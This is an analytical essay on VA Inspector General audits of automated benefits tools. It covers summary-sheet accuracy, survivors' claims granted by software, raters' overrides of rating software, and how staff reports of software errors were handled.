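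VA did compare speed. Its automation office reported in January 2023 that a blood pressure claim took 25.1 days with automation and 61.3 days without. But VA's chief of quality sampling acknowledged that the pilot's claims might have moved faster because staff gave them priority. Staff cannot give every claim priority, so VA could lose some of that gain as it expands the tool.

### Why VA scored the sheets 100 per cent accurate

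Starting in mid-2022, VA's local quality reviewers examined the summary sheets for 167 of the pilot's 183 claims, including most of those in the OIG's early sample, and VA reported 100 per cent accuracy. A contractor then took over the reviews and by January 2023 had found errors in all 37 sheets it had examined.

When the OIG raised the contradiction in November 2022, the automation office's leaders could not explain it. One suggested that the local reviewers lacked expertise in automation. VA's formal response the following August gave a more convincing reason. The reviewers had noticed deficiencies and referred them to the automation office, which checked only whether the automation logic was technically faulty, decided that it was not, and reported a perfect score. If the software left a reading off a sheet because it could not decipher a doctor's handwriting, the office would presumably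 have counted the sheet as accurate.

In engineering, verification means checking that a program does what its designers specified, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. VA's 100 per cent figure came from verification. Raters needed validation, because a program can follow its specification exactly and still leave out half the evidence.

The contractor's figure also needs some care, because the OIG did not explain how the contractor chose the 37 sheets or how serious an error had to be to count. The contractor may have used a stricter definition of an error than the OIG, which passed about half the sheets it read.

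None of these figures measured whether the raters' decisions were right. VA left that to its ordinary quality reviews, which had covered three of the 183 claims and found no errors. Three claims are too few to show much about accuracy, because even if 27 per cent of the pilot's decisions were wrong, three chosen at random would all be right about 40 per cent of the time. As of February 2023, VA had no plans to check the accuracy of the pilot's decisions in any other way.

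### VA's objections to the blood pressure audit

VA accepted the errors the auditors had found but objected to how they presented them. It had recommended that the OIG bring in a technologist. It also wanted the missing readings described as limitations of text recognition and language processing, and thought the OIG should have allowed for the office being new and the tool being a proof of concept. VA cited its plan, called Verify, Validate, Graduate, to test the tool in stages before releasing it more widely.

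The OIG replied that it had set out to learn whether the sheets were accurate and supported correct decisions, and did not need to assess the technology to do so. It noted that VA had finalised the plan only in December 2022, a year after raters began using the sheets on real claims. The plan still relied on ordinary quality reviews to catch wrong decisions. The OIG has the stronger case here, because an incorrect rating affects a veteran in the same way whether or not the software is experimental. But the audit gives little sense of which faults VA could fix quickly and which came from handwriting that no software of the time read well, and a technologist would have helped to distinguish them.

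VA also declined to tie its checks on the sheets to the accuracy of final decisions. It argued that there was "no direct link (or causation)" between the two because raters weigh all the evidence themselves. The link is hard to measure, but the claim with the missing third reading is an example of it. In the same response, VA said it was confident that the tool would make decisions more accurate, which could happen only if there were a link.

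In its response, VA reported early figures from quality reviews of individual raters, in which 97 per cent of automated blood pressure ratings were accurate, against 94.89 per cent of decisions made without automation. VA did not say how many reviews the 97 per cent was based on. If there were 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 92 to 99 per cent, which includes 94.89 per cent. The tool also accepts only claims that pass its suitability checks, and these may be easier to decide.

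### Changes to the tool since the pilot

The 2023 findings are now mostly out of date as a measure of Automated Decision Support, because VA has changed the tool a good deal. In November 2022 VA added context to the sheets, so a rater could see when a record mentioned high blood pressure only to rule it out. The auditors found that the examples VA gave them still did not show whether a reading came from a time of distress. In February 2023 VA began pulling its treatment records from a single combined file, which removed duplicates. It also started reprogramming the tool to reflect the rule requiring three readings.

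VA's contracts now required vendors to interpret typed records with 95 per cent accuracy and handwritten records with 85 per cent. These targets may allow more errors than they appear to. If 95 per cent is the chance of reading each typed item correctly, and mistakes are independent, a sheet with 20 items would have no errors only about 36 per cent of the time.

In mid-2023 the tool handled less than 8 per cent of VA's blood pressure claims. VA has since extended it to many other conditions, and by December 2025 the OIG had accepted VA's progress on the audit's recommendations. Jason Anderson, a rater in Boise until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It let Anderson process more claims, but often missed evidence or made errors that Anderson had to fix. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) quotes VA employees as saying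 that the tool's mistakes can delay benefits or cause them to be denied. These accounts are good evidence that the tool still makes mistakes, but measuring how often would require another random sample.

### Survivors' claims granted by software

The 2026 audit examined a process with no rater to catch mistakes. Survivors can receive monthly payments if a veteran's death was service-connected, meaning it resulted from an injury or illness linked to military service. Software granted 8,488 claims for these payments between September 2023 and August 2024. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that about 8,100 of them fell within the scope of its review, which excluded automated grants made on other legal grounds, such as a veteran's total disability at the time of death.

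Early testing had suggested more mistakes in claims where high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death. There were only about 1,000 of these claims, so a simple random sample of 160 would have contained about 19 of them. The auditors instead drew 80 claims from this group and 80 from the rest. They then weighted the results so that the extra blood pressure claims would not distort the totals. Each blood pressure claim in the sample represented about 12 in the population, and each of the others represented about 90.

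The auditors sorted the errors into three classes. Monetary errors break the law and lead to an improper payment. Legal errors also break the law but may not affect entitlement, for example when a letter omits something Congress requires. Procedural deficiencies depart from VA's manual without changing what the survivor receives. A single decision could have all three.

| Defect | Class | Found in sample of 160 | Estimate for about 8,100 grants |
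|---|---|---|---|
| Improper payment | Monetary | 9 | 418 (at least 189) |
| Incomplete evidence in the decision | Legal and procedural | 160 | At least 7,969 |
| No favourable findings in the letter | Legal | 145 | 7,166 (at least 7,020) |
| No long explanation of the decision | Procedural | 159 | At least 7,881 |
| Internal code sheet in the wrong order | Procedural | 134 | About 6,500 |

The OIG's headline figures for payment errors, at least 2 per cent of decisions and at least $2.7 million, are deliberately low. After weighting, the nine payment errors give a best estimate of 418 claims, or about 5 per cent, and $6.7 million. Because nine is a small number to project from, the auditors instead reported a lower limit that the true figure should exceed nine times in ten. The full 90 per cent interval for the money runs from $1.6 million to $11.8 million.

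Some of the nine errors were overpayments and some were underpayments. The software granted benefits for conditions unrelated to military service, failed to verify that a claimant was eligible, or set the wrong start date. It also failed to pay some surviving spouses an additional amount they were due for a caregiver.

In one case, the veteran had a service-connected disability for high blood pressure, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different disease, as the cause of death. VA needed a medical opinion to connect the two, but the software approved the claim within two days, and the payments came to $22,692. A rater might have made the same mistake, but another rater might have caught it in the next file, whereas a fixed rule repeats it in every similar file.

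### Nearly all defective, mostly right to grant

The OIG found that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect, but that the evidence supported most of the grants. Both findings can be true because VA can be right to grant a claim and still break a rule in deciding it. For example, VA might pay a widow the right amount from the right date but send her a letter that lists only the death certificate as evidence, although it also had proof of her marriage. That decision would be defective, even though the payment was correct, because the law requires a summary of the evidence.

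The defects were so common because the software produced every decision with the same rules and templates. All 160 claims in the sample had the same defect, so it is very unlikely that more than about 2 per cent of the population was free of it. Auditors checked another 20 decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. Twenty claims are too few to estimate a rate of improper payments, but enough to confirm that such a widespread fault had persisted.

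A missing favourable finding is a more serious defect than a code sheet in the wrong order, which is an internal matter and does not affect the survivor. Favourable findings are conclusions in the claimant's favour, such as that the death was service-connected. They bind VA in any later decision unless VA shows a clear and unmistakable error, but a survivor who has never seen the finding is less able to rely on it.

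The missing long explanations are weaker evidence against the software than the count of 159 suggests. Staff told the auditors that employees also often used the short form, and VA has since stopped requiring the long form for both automated and manual decisions. As in the blood pressure audit, the OIG did not sample manual decisions, so it could not say whether letters written by staff were better.

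Some of the press coverage missed these distinctions. The headline of a story by the North Carolina public radio station WFDD, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, suggested that nearly all the survivors had lost out, but the best estimate is that about 5 per cent of the grants led to an improper payment. WFDD also described the whole $2.7 million as overpayments, as did Nieberg (2026) in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, for the military news site Task & Purpose.

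Nieberg also reported that the overpayments might mean the system was rejecting legitimate claims, but noted that the auditors had found no examples. They could not have found any, because the software cannot refuse a claim and they sampled only claims it had granted. Staff may wrongly refuse some of the claims the software passes to them, but the audit did not test those decisions.

The OIG added to the confusion. Its online summary suggests that at least 8,000 decisions or letters omitted favourable findings. In the full audit, that figure refers to incomplete evidence, and about 7,000 omitted favourable findings. Thomas was more careful in July 2026, telling Congress that almost all the decisions and letters had legal or procedural problems, especially with required notifications.

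### VA's objections and its checklist for automated decisions

VA disputed part of the audit. It maintained in its formal response that the automated decisions met all legal requirements, because the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and lets VA put them in either the decision or the letter. But the findings had appeared in neither, and the OIG found that the letters usually referred survivors to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. VA's own pension staff had agreed with the OIG's conclusion in May 2025.

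VA also complained that the OIG had not explained how it determined that blood pressure claims were "more prone to error". The OIG replied that it had not concluded this. It had sampled extra blood pressure claims to test a suspicion. At the start, it had shared the method with VA's chief of quality sampling and heard no concerns.

VA reasonably argued that the OIG should have published results for the two groups separately, though the published totals allow an estimate. With weights of about 12 and 90, the only split of nine payment errors that gives roughly 418 is five among the blood pressure claims and four among the others. Five out of 80 and four out of 80 are practically the same, so the sample does not support the early suspicion. The extra blood pressure claims did not distort the overall estimates, because the weights corrected for them.

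VA's own reviewers had missed most of the defects because of the checklist they used for automated claims. It dealt mainly with whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit. Reviewers did not check for favourable findings, and did not have to assess thoroughly the evidence cited in a decision or letter. The checklist for claims decided by staff covered whether the decision summarised the evidence fully, whether VA had gathered the right evidence, and whether the overall decision was appropriate. VA's other reviews of the system had produced no recommendations for improving it during the audit period. An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists as early as April 2020.

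VA defended having two checklists by saying that manual claims need checks for variation between the people who process them, while automated claims follow fixed rules. This is partly right, because if software fills in every letter from the same template, reviewers need not look for the same omission in hundreds of letters. But somebody has to compare the template with the law at least once, and the automated checklist did not require this. The OIG said the checklists could differ as long as reviewers could detect decisions and letters that broke the law or departed from the manual. VA agreed to revise the automated checklist.

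The two audits found much the same weakness in VA's quality control. VA had defined errors so narrowly that its reviews could not reveal the main problem. In the blood pressure pilot, it counted a sheet as accurate if the automation logic had worked as designed. For survivors' claims, its reviewers focused on whether the software had followed its rules and reached the right result.

The OIG also faulted VA for not telling Congress in its modernisation plan that software was granting some survivors' claims from start to finish. VA's lawyers had advised in August 2022 that the PACT Act's principles on automation were aspirational and did not prevent VA from paying certain survivors automatically. Even if they were right, the Act required VA to describe how it would apply the principles, so VA still had reason to mention the practice.

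### VA's published accuracy rates

VA's regular accuracy rates, which might seem an easier way to judge its tools than re-examining files, depend on what is counted. In April 2026 VA told Congress that its accuracy over the previous 12 months was 94.02 per cent, the highest in two years, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. This rate counts individual medical issues. At the same hearing, Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that the rate for whole claims was 83.31 per cent, Government Executive reported.

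The two rates are consistent. If VA decides each issue correctly 94 per cent of the time and a claim has three issues, all three will be right about 83 per cent of the time (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). Sandra Flint, a senior benefits official, told the committee that VA prefers to count by issue because it shows where the mistakes are. Counting by issue makes sense for managing raters, but the rate for whole claims matters more to a veteran with several conditions.

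Both rates come from reviews that are less strict than an OIG audit. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits at the OIG, told NOTUS for *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) that VA's reviewers use a limited checklist, while the OIG's auditors look for any departure from VA policy or federal law. "We find a higher error rate," she said. Disabled American Veterans, an advocacy group, has asked the OIG to examine how VA produces its figures.

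VA officials have nevertheless credited automated tools with improving accuracy, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. According to figures in The War Horse, accuracy by issue was close to 97 per cent in spring 2022, when the summary tool was a small pilot. It fell to 90 per cent around the end of the Biden administration, by which time VA had extended the tool to well over 100 conditions, and then recovered to about 94 per cent. Depending on the starting date, one could blame automation for the decline or credit it with the recovery.

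Too much else changed for these rates to isolate the tool's effect. VA hired some 10,000 claims processors around the time of the PACT Act, and new raters make more mistakes until they gain experience. VA also made overtime mandatory for long periods. Employees told NOTUS that managers pressed them for speed more than accuracy. The rates also combine claims that went through the tool with claims that did not, so even a sharp improvement in the claims that used it might not show in the average.

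To measure the tool's effect, VA would have to compare similar claims decided with and without it. Ideally, VA would assign claims at random and have reviewers check the decisions without knowing which ones involved the tool. VA was well placed to do this in mid-2023, when raters still decided more than nine in ten blood pressure claims without the tool. The comparison becomes harder as VA extends the tool to more claims, because fewer are decided without it.

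## Judging the official who overrides the software

By re-examining finished claims, auditors can learn how many decisions were wrong, but not whether raters were right when they disagreed with the software. The VA Office of Inspector General examined that narrower question in its May 2026 review of VA's rating software. The auditors sampled overrides made between April and September 2024 and judged whether each rater had good grounds to override and had entered a proper reason.

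The OIG called an override "warranted" if it complied with regulation, policy or procedure. Many overrides are warranted, because raters have to override the software when its fixed rules do not fit the evidence in a claim or have not been updated to match current policy.

### The five types of override

The evaluation builder and the effective date builder are calculators. A rater enters the details of a disability, and the evaluation builder returns a diagnostic code and a percentage. The effective date builder suggests the date VA should start paying.

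The remaining types of override concern warnings. One warning appears when a rater is about to order a repeat medical examination that federal regulations may not allow. Another is against "pyramiding", VA's word for rating the same symptoms under two diagnostic codes. A housebound warning appears when a veteran seems to qualify for an extra payment because one disability is rated at 100 per cent and others together come to at least 60 per cent.

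| Override | What the rater does | What the rater must enter |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examination | Orders a repeat examination despite a warning | A reason from a list |
| Pyramiding | Keeps two ratings despite a warning that they overlap | A typed explanation |
| Housebound | Goes past a warning to consider the extra payment | A reason from a list |
| Evaluation builder | Changes the calculated code or percentage | A reason from a list and a typed explanation |
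| Effective date builder | Changes the suggested start date | A rule selected in the software and a typed explanation |

### What the auditors sampled and found

The software had recorded 56,120 overrides in the six months, but raters sometimes reverse an override before they finish a decision. The auditors divided the recorded overrides into five groups by type and drew a random sample from each, 298 in all. They set aside 54 that they could not confirm in the finished decision. From the other 244, they estimated that about 50,800 of the recorded overrides were real.

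| Override | Estimated number | Sampled | Wrong to override | Right to override, poor reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-examination | 664 | 137 | 85 | 9 |
| Pyramiding | 25,949 | 61 | 11 | 11 |
| Housebound | 11,371 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation builder | 12,608 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective date builder | 162 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

All 46 sampled overrides of the housebound warning and the two calculators were warranted. The OIG projected that about 9,900, or 37 per cent, of the estimated 26,600 re-examination and pyramiding overrides were unwarranted or badly justified. Raters should not have overridden the software in about 5,200 of these cases, and in the other 4,700 or so they were right to override it but gave a poor reason.

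The OIG estimated, after weighting, that raters were wrong to make 73 per cent of re-examination overrides, by far the highest rate of any type. One rater had granted a temporary 100 per cent rating that should have dropped to 10 per cent after six months, but overrode the warning, scheduled a re-examination and continued the 100 per cent rating. VA overpaid the veteran about $16,000 and spent about $490 on an unnecessary examination.

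But re-examination overrides make up only about 1 per cent of all overrides. The auditors drew more than half of their sample from this group, reading roughly one in five of them, but read only one pyramiding override in 425. Since pyramiding accounts for nearly all of the 9,900, that estimate is based mainly on 22 cases, and its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7,200 to 12,500. The auditors said they had considered likely error rates and practical limits when they set the sample size, and VA had already reported a problem with re-examination overrides in December 2024. Even so, a larger pyramiding sample would have done more to make the estimate precise.

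### The flat-foot case and the cost of wrong overrides

The OIG illustrated pyramiding with a veteran who had flat feet and plantar fasciitis, a painful condition of the sole. The rater granted benefits for both, rating the flat feet at 30 per cent and the plantar fasciitis at 10 per cent. The software warned that the two ratings might overlap, and the rater overrode the warning.

The auditors read the decision and found that the rater had used pain in the feet to support both percentages. VA may not pay twice for the same symptom, even when a veteran has two diagnoses. The rater was therefore wrong to override the warning, and the veteran received about $3,700 too much. VA agreed with the finding.

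If the 10 per cent rating had rested on a symptom that the other rating did not cover, the rater would have been right to override the warning. If the rater had then typed only "two diagnoses", the auditors might still have rejected the reason, because having two diagnoses does not rule out the shared symptoms that the warning was about. The software would log an override in every case, so the auditors had to read the decision and the evidence to tell the cases apart.

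Of the 96 unwarranted overrides in the sample, 12 had already cost VA a total of about $67,200. Most of that was improper benefit payments, and about $6,300 was for examinations. Seventy-six of the 96 could affect future payments or lead to unnecessary examinations, which may matter more in the long run.

The $67,200 covers only the sampled cases. FedScoop's *VA OIG*, a news story about the review, called it a small fraction of the $152.5 billion that VA paid disabled veterans in fiscal year 2024, but that compares the cost of a dozen overrides with a year's spending on the whole programme. If the flat-foot case carries the same weight as the other pyramiding cases, it alone would represent about $1.6 million in overpayments. A projection from one case is a very unreliable estimate, but it shows that the true cost could be many times the published figure.

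### Judging reasons without a written standard

VA had never told raters what a justification should contain. The auditors searched laws, regulations and VA procedures and found no definition. They asked the Compensation Service, which replied that a justification would explain how the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". The auditors applied this definition to reasons that raters had entered in 2024, before the Compensation Service supplied it.

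The professional rules for inspectors general allow this. *Quality Standards for Inspection and Evaluation* (2020), issued by CIGIE, the council of US inspectors general, calls for criteria that are relevant, reliable, objective and suited to the context. Its examples include laws, agency policies and expert opinion. When there is no written definition, one from the office that sets policy on disability claims is a sensible choice.

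The standard is not very objective, though, because "correct", "acceptable" and "reasonable" are different requirements, and two auditors could easily disagree about the same justification. Neither of the worked examples in the review quotes what the rater entered, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the rejected reasons were. The OIG also classed every unwarranted override as having an invalid justification, so a rater who misread an ambiguous medical record but explained that reading clearly would have been faulted for both the override and the justification.

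VA's own quality staff would probably not have charged raters with these errors. A quality consultant in the Compensation Service told the auditors that reviewers could not cite an error until VA told raters what counts as a valid justification.

Social Security goes further in protecting adjudicators. Under SSA's *Substitution of Judgment (SOJ) in the Quality Review Process* (2025), a reviewer who finds a correct decision with a poor or missing explanation writes a proper one instead of sending the case back. Reviewers also may not replace an adjudicator's judgement with their own when both fit the evidence and the policy. In one of the agency's examples, a medical consultant finds that a claimant can occasionally lift 20 pounds, and the reviewing doctor concludes from the same evidence that the limit is 50. The reviewing doctor must accept the first assessment. By this standard, the 4,700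 correct decisions with poor reasons in the OIG's count would not be errors, and the error total would fall from about 9,900 to 5,200.

It is fair to criticize VA for the 4,700 cases, because it required reasons for years without saying what it wanted. The OIG addressed its recommendations to VA's leadership, and all 31 employees who discussed the matter with the auditors agreed that guidance would help. It would be unfair to blame individual raters for these cases. The finding of 5,200 wrong decisions is better supported, because the auditors judged them against rules that already applied, and VA accepted the results.

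The way the software asks for a reason may also affect whether raters give a valid one. When they override a pyramiding result, they only have to type something in a box, and they gave an invalid reason for 11 of the 50 sampled overrides that they were right to make. The two calculators require them to make a selection and also type an explanation, and none of the 36 sampled overrides there had an invalid reason. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, although changes to a calculated result may be easier to explain.

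### How raters stopped getting feedback

In January 2018, VA required the quality teams in its regional offices to review overrides. A reviewer decided whether an override was warranted, told the rater if it was not, and followed up on the correction. The Compensation Service supplied the lists of overrides to review but found them inefficient to produce. Raters had already reversed some of the overrides on the lists, and most of the rest were correct. The Compensation Service withdrew the review procedures in February 2019, and VA removed the requirement in July 2020.

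As VA argued, most overrides were correct, about 90 per cent of them in 2024 by the OIG's estimates. But that figure covers all overrides, and most of the re-examination overrides were wrong. Raters made only about 110 of those a month nationwide, so VA could have reviewed every one and checked a small sample of the other overrides.

Unreviewed overrides accumulated in the override review tab, the screen VA had built for its quality teams. Three of the four offices the auditors visited had reviews pending since 2017, and the fourth had some from 2018. One office had more than 15,000 pending reviews. The oldest entries date from when review was still required, so offices had left some overrides unreviewed even then.

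A manager said that the tab had no good way to filter entries and that staff had to move through them one page at a time. Several quality reviewers had no access to the tab, and some staff did not know it existed. The Compensation Service could not see the entries. A separate dashboard for managers covered only 90 days at a time, did not show whether anyone had reviewed an override, and included overrides that raters had later reversed.

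Some regional staff told the auditors they believed their overrides were accurate because they had received no criticism through quality review. That conclusion was natural but mistaken, since ordinary quality review does not specifically cover overrides.

VA has since agreed to bring back reviews with individual feedback and is testing a new dashboard. How good the feedback is will depend on the quality teams, whose record is mixed. In July 2020, VA OIG reported that quality specialists had missed errors. It also estimated that in 430 of 870 cases, regional managers had improperly overturned errors the specialists did find.

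In its summary of the review, the OIG blamed the two oversight screens and the lack of guidance and regular reviews. These causes only partly explain the pattern, because raters had no guidance or regular reviews for any of the five types, yet the auditors found errors in only two. One possible reason is that raters usually change a calculated result because they have noticed something wrong with it, whereas a re-examination warning enforces a legal limit that a rater may not know well. This reasoning holds only if the other three types were free of errors.

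### Two checks on the types with no errors

A small sample can contain no errors even when the group it came from contains quite a few. If raters were wrong in 12 per cent of their evaluation-builder overrides, each override would have an 88 per cent chance of being right, and a random sample of 24 would contain no mistakes about 5 per cent of the time (0.88 to the power of 24). By the usual 95 per cent standard, the sample therefore rules out error rates above about 12 per cent but not lower ones. An error rate of 12 per cent across 12,600 overrides would mean about 1,500 mistakes in six months.

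The housebound sample is weaker still. All ten overrides in it were correct, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26 per cent, or roughly 2,900 mistakes. The OIG nevertheless wrote that the 24,100 overrides in the three types were warranted. Its published confidence interval also omits this uncertainty, because a stratum with no errors in the sample adds nothing to the calculated margin of error.

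A bigger problem is that VA's own figures conflict with the OIG's result. In fiscal year 2025, the Compensation Service evaluated overrides of the evaluation builder and found about 64 per cent accurate. If that were the true rate for the overrides the OIG sampled, the chance of drawing 24 correct ones in a row would be about 1 in 45,000. The OIG did not say how many overrides VA examined, but a small sample would not explain the gap. Even if VA had examined only 25 and found 16 accurate, two random samples from the same population would differ this much only about one time in a thousand.

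VA and the OIG either applied different standards or looked at different kinds of override. VA may have counted a poor justification as an inaccuracy where the OIG did not, or concentrated on conditions or offices where it expected problems. VA does not seem to have been consistently stricter. When VA staff analysed re-examination overrides in fiscal year 2024, they judged about 56 per cent accurate, while the OIG considered only about 27 per cent warranted.

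Different standards would not be surprising, since they exist even within the Compensation Service. In August, VA OIG (2026) found that staff in the Service's policy, procedures, training and quality assurance offices had interpreted the same regulation on pain differently.

The OIG reported VA's 64 per cent figure but did not reconcile it with its own finding of 24 out of 24. The difference is large enough to change the main result. If 36 per cent of evaluation-builder overrides were inaccurate, the OIG's estimate of 9,900 would rise by about 4,500. The two offices could resolve the difference by exchanging a few dozen cases and deciding them again.

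### The wrong outputs that raters accepted

The review started from a list of overrides, so it could find mistakes that raters made by disagreeing with the software but not mistakes they made by agreeing with it.

| | Rater accepts the output | Rater overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct use of the tool: not sampled | Unwarranted override: about 5,200 |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance: not sampled | Warranted override: about 45,600 |

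The table is slightly simplified, because a rater can also replace one wrong result with another. If a warning should have appeared but didn't, the case belongs in the lower left cell, because the rater had nothing to override.

To measure over-reliance, an auditor needs to know what share of the wrong outputs raters accepted. The OIG's figures suggest that raters caught about 45,600 wrong outputs in six months. That would be 90 per cent of the total if they accepted another 5,000 and half if they accepted another 45,600, and the review is equally compatible with both. Researchers studying automation bias can plant wrong outputs in an experiment and count how many the participants accept, but an auditor has to find wrong outputs in real cases.

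One way to do so is to sample decisions whether or not the rater overrode anything. The VA OIG did this for start dates in an earlier audit, *The PACT Act Has Complicated Determining When Veterans’ Benefits Payments Should Take Effect* (2025), which re-examined 100 claims related to the PACT Act that VA had completed between August 2022 and August 2023. In 24 of them, the rater had set the wrong start date or had not gathered the evidence needed to set the right one. In the 2026 review, by contrast, the date was correct in all 12 sampled overrides of the effective date builder.

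The two samples cover different periods and claims, and the earlier audit did not report how many of the 24 raters had used the builder. Its results therefore do not measure over-reliance. But anyone who saw only the 12 correct overrides would conclude that raters handled start dates very well.

Another approach starts from a known fault in the tool. VA OIG's *VBA’s Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) examined a calculator in the same rating software that works out extra payments for severe disabilities. The auditors entered combinations of disabilities and compared the results with the law. In one test, they described a veteran with very poor vision in one eye and only light perception in the other. The calculator returned no extra payment, although the law provides for one. A rater who relied on that result would have underpaid the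 veteran by $1,153.65 a month.

The combinations were hypothetical, and the OIG could not determine how often raters had relied on the wrong results in real claims. A rater might have noticed the mistake, or another reviewer might have caught it, since most of the affected decisions needed a second signature. Raters could also choose an older calculator, in which the auditors found no errors, and the auditors could not tell which calculator a rater had used without opening the claim folder.

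However, VA requires raters to save a copy of the calculator's result in that folder. An auditor could find veterans with the affected combinations of disabilities, open their folders and count how many raters had accepted a wrong result. That count would fill the lower left cell for at least one tool. The work would be slow because each faulty combination affects a different group of veterans.

Overrides are easier to judge if officials respond to every recommendation, whether or not they agree with it. In a case before the ICO, the UK's information rights regulator, the Home Office described a rule-based tool that recommends which immigration cases staff should consider next. Staff accept or reject each recommendation, and the department said it sets no targets for either. If the department records both responses, an auditor could draw a sample from each.

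Only raters who disagree with the software have to explain themselves, and VA's plan to review overrides again would add to this imbalance. Reviewing some accepted outputs as well would give VA a first estimate of over-reliance, and raters would have less reason to agree with the software just to avoid scrutiny.

### Using correct overrides to find faults in the tool

Every warranted override is a sign that the software did not fit the case. The OIG's estimates imply that raters were right to dismiss about 21,300 of the 25,900 pyramiding warnings they overrode (82 per cent), but only about 27 per cent of the re-examination warnings they overrode. VA could therefore make the pyramiding warning more selective, but should probably make the re-examination warning harder to dismiss.

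To learn more than this, VA would have to sort the overrides by the rule that produced each output and the reason the rater gave. For example, some veterans first submit an "intent to file", a notice that can preserve an earlier start date. If raters corrected the suggested start date in 200 of every 1,000 claims with this notice but in only 10 of every 1,000 other claims, a programmer would know which rule to inspect first. If the higher rate fell after a repair, VA would have some evidence that the repair had worked.

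This needs better records than VA had in 2024. VA would need to exclude overrides that raters later reversed and check a sample of the rest to confirm that the rater was right. Raters would have to give informative reasons for their overrides, which is a better argument for clear justifications than catching raters' mistakes. VA would also need to count how often the software produced each output, because 200 overrides would be two-thirds of the warnings if raters saw 300 but less than 1% if they saw 30,000.

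A low override count does not necessarily mean that a tool works well. Raters overrode the effective date builder only about 160 times in six months. Yet in the OIG's 2025 audit of start dates, every claims processor the auditors asked said that its results were not always accurate. Many said that they had to change the result and so already needed to know the right date. Raters may also enter a date without using the builder, so those who have given up on it do not add to the override count.

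Overrides also reveal only the faults that raters notice. A rater who knew the rules on blindness could have spotted the calculator's mistake and found the right payment another way, but one who used the calculator because those rules are hard to remember would have had little reason to question it.

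## What happens when staff report an error

A rater who spots a mistake in a summary sheet can correct that claim and move on without reporting the mistake. That veteran gets the right decision, but the fault stays in the software, and the next rater may not notice it. The tool improves only if someone tells the people who run it about the fault and they act on the report.

### From a mistake to a repair

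A working channel for error reports needs seven steps, and each should leave something an auditor can check.

| Step | What has to happen | What an auditor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone compares the output with the evidence or the law | Errors in a random sample that staff had already spotted |
| Record | The reporter saves the output, with the claim number and date | Reports that let a stranger reproduce the fault |
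| Sort | Someone judges how serious the fault is and how many claims it may affect | A priority and the reason for it |
| Find the cause | A specialist traces the fault to a rule, a data source or an instruction | A written diagnosis |
| Fix | The agency changes the tool or withdraws it | A repeat test on the reported case |
| Reply | The agency tells the reporter what it decided and why | A dated answer |
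| Reopen | The agency finds earlier claims with the same fault and corrects them | A list of claims and the result for each |

Staff who report an error have to save the tool's output because tools change. VA updates Automated Decision Support every few weeks, so by the time a programmer opens the claim, the software may produce a different sheet from the same file. Without the original sheet, a report that the tool "missed a reading" is almost useless.

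The number of reports is a poor guide to how serious a fault is. A misspelt heading on every letter might prompt dozens of reports, while a calculation that fails only for veterans with a rare combination of disabilities might prompt just one, even though it could cost each of those veterans thousands of dollars a year.

Replying to staff who report an error is partly a courtesy, but it also corrects misunderstandings, since some staff will have misread the file or the policy. If the agency is wrong, staff can object only after hearing its reasons.

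An agency can easily forget the last step, because repairing the tool seems to solve the problem. But the repair doesn't help claimants who have already received a wrong decision.

### The ticket VA closed within a month

In April 2020 a VA analyst noticed that automated decisions on survivors' claims listed only the death certificate as evidence, although VA had received other documents. The analyst reported this in VA's system for tracking software defects and improvement requests. VA did not begin phasing in the automation until the following month, so the analyst was probably looking at test decisions. VA could have changed the template before most survivors received a defective decision.

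The VA Office of Inspector General found the ticket in the tracking system years later, when it audited these claims. It concluded that the Pension and Fiduciary Service, which runs survivors' benefits, had taken no action because it believed VA was already meeting its legal duty. The Service reasoned that the decision would list the death certificate and the notification letter would list the application. VA closed the ticket the same month.

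There was some basis for this reasoning. The law requires VA to summarise the evidence it considered, and VA's manual allows a letter to leave out evidence if the claimant also receives a decision that lists it. But VA had considered more than the application and the death certificate. The decisions often left out the documents it had used to confirm that the claimant was the veteran's surviving spouse, and the letters did not list them either. The letters typically had vague entries such as "The application", without the form number or the date VA received it, both of which the manual required. The date matters because it can determine when payments should start.

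Pension and Fiduciary staff agreed with the auditors about the missing evidence in March 2025, almost five years after the analyst's report. By then the software had been issuing decisions with the same defect for years, and every decision in the auditors' sample had it.

The Service had written the automation rules and also decided whether the analyst's complaint about them was valid, which was a weakness in the process. The OIG's account mentions no legal advice on the ticket. When a report alleges that software is breaking the law, an agency could, at little cost, ask a lawyer or another office to review it before closing it. VA's automation office later judged complaints about its own work in much the same way in the blood pressure pilot.

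The OIG did not say whether anyone explained the decision to the analyst. Someone who knew the reason might have replied that both documents still lacked proof of marriage.

After VA closed the ticket, few people could have noticed the defect again. No rater saw these decisions, and the quality checklist for automated claims did not require a thorough review of the evidence the decisions cited. Survivors received the letters, but because their claims had succeeded, they had little reason to check the list of evidence.

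The ticket is strong evidence that VA knew about the defect before the rollout, which would have been hard to establish from interviews five years later. It doesn't show how often VA dismisses valid reports, and the OIG did not publish how many tickets concerned this software or what share of them VA closed without changing anything. To find out, an auditor could check a random sample of closed tickets to see whether each fault is still there. Figures on how quickly an agency closes its tickets would not help, because this ticket would have counted as a success.

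### The special monthly compensation calculator

Special monthly compensation is VA's extra payment for severe disabilities, and the law sets many levels for different combinations of disabilities. The levels the OIG tested ranged from $4,651.06 to $10,697.23 a month for a veteran with no dependants, at the rates effective from December 2023.

VA requires raters to use a calculator because the rules are hard to learn. Until October 2024, raters could choose between two. The older one, from 2011, is on an internal web page, and raters copy its results into the rating software by hand. The newer one, which VA had released by 2017, is part of the rating software and fills in the results automatically.

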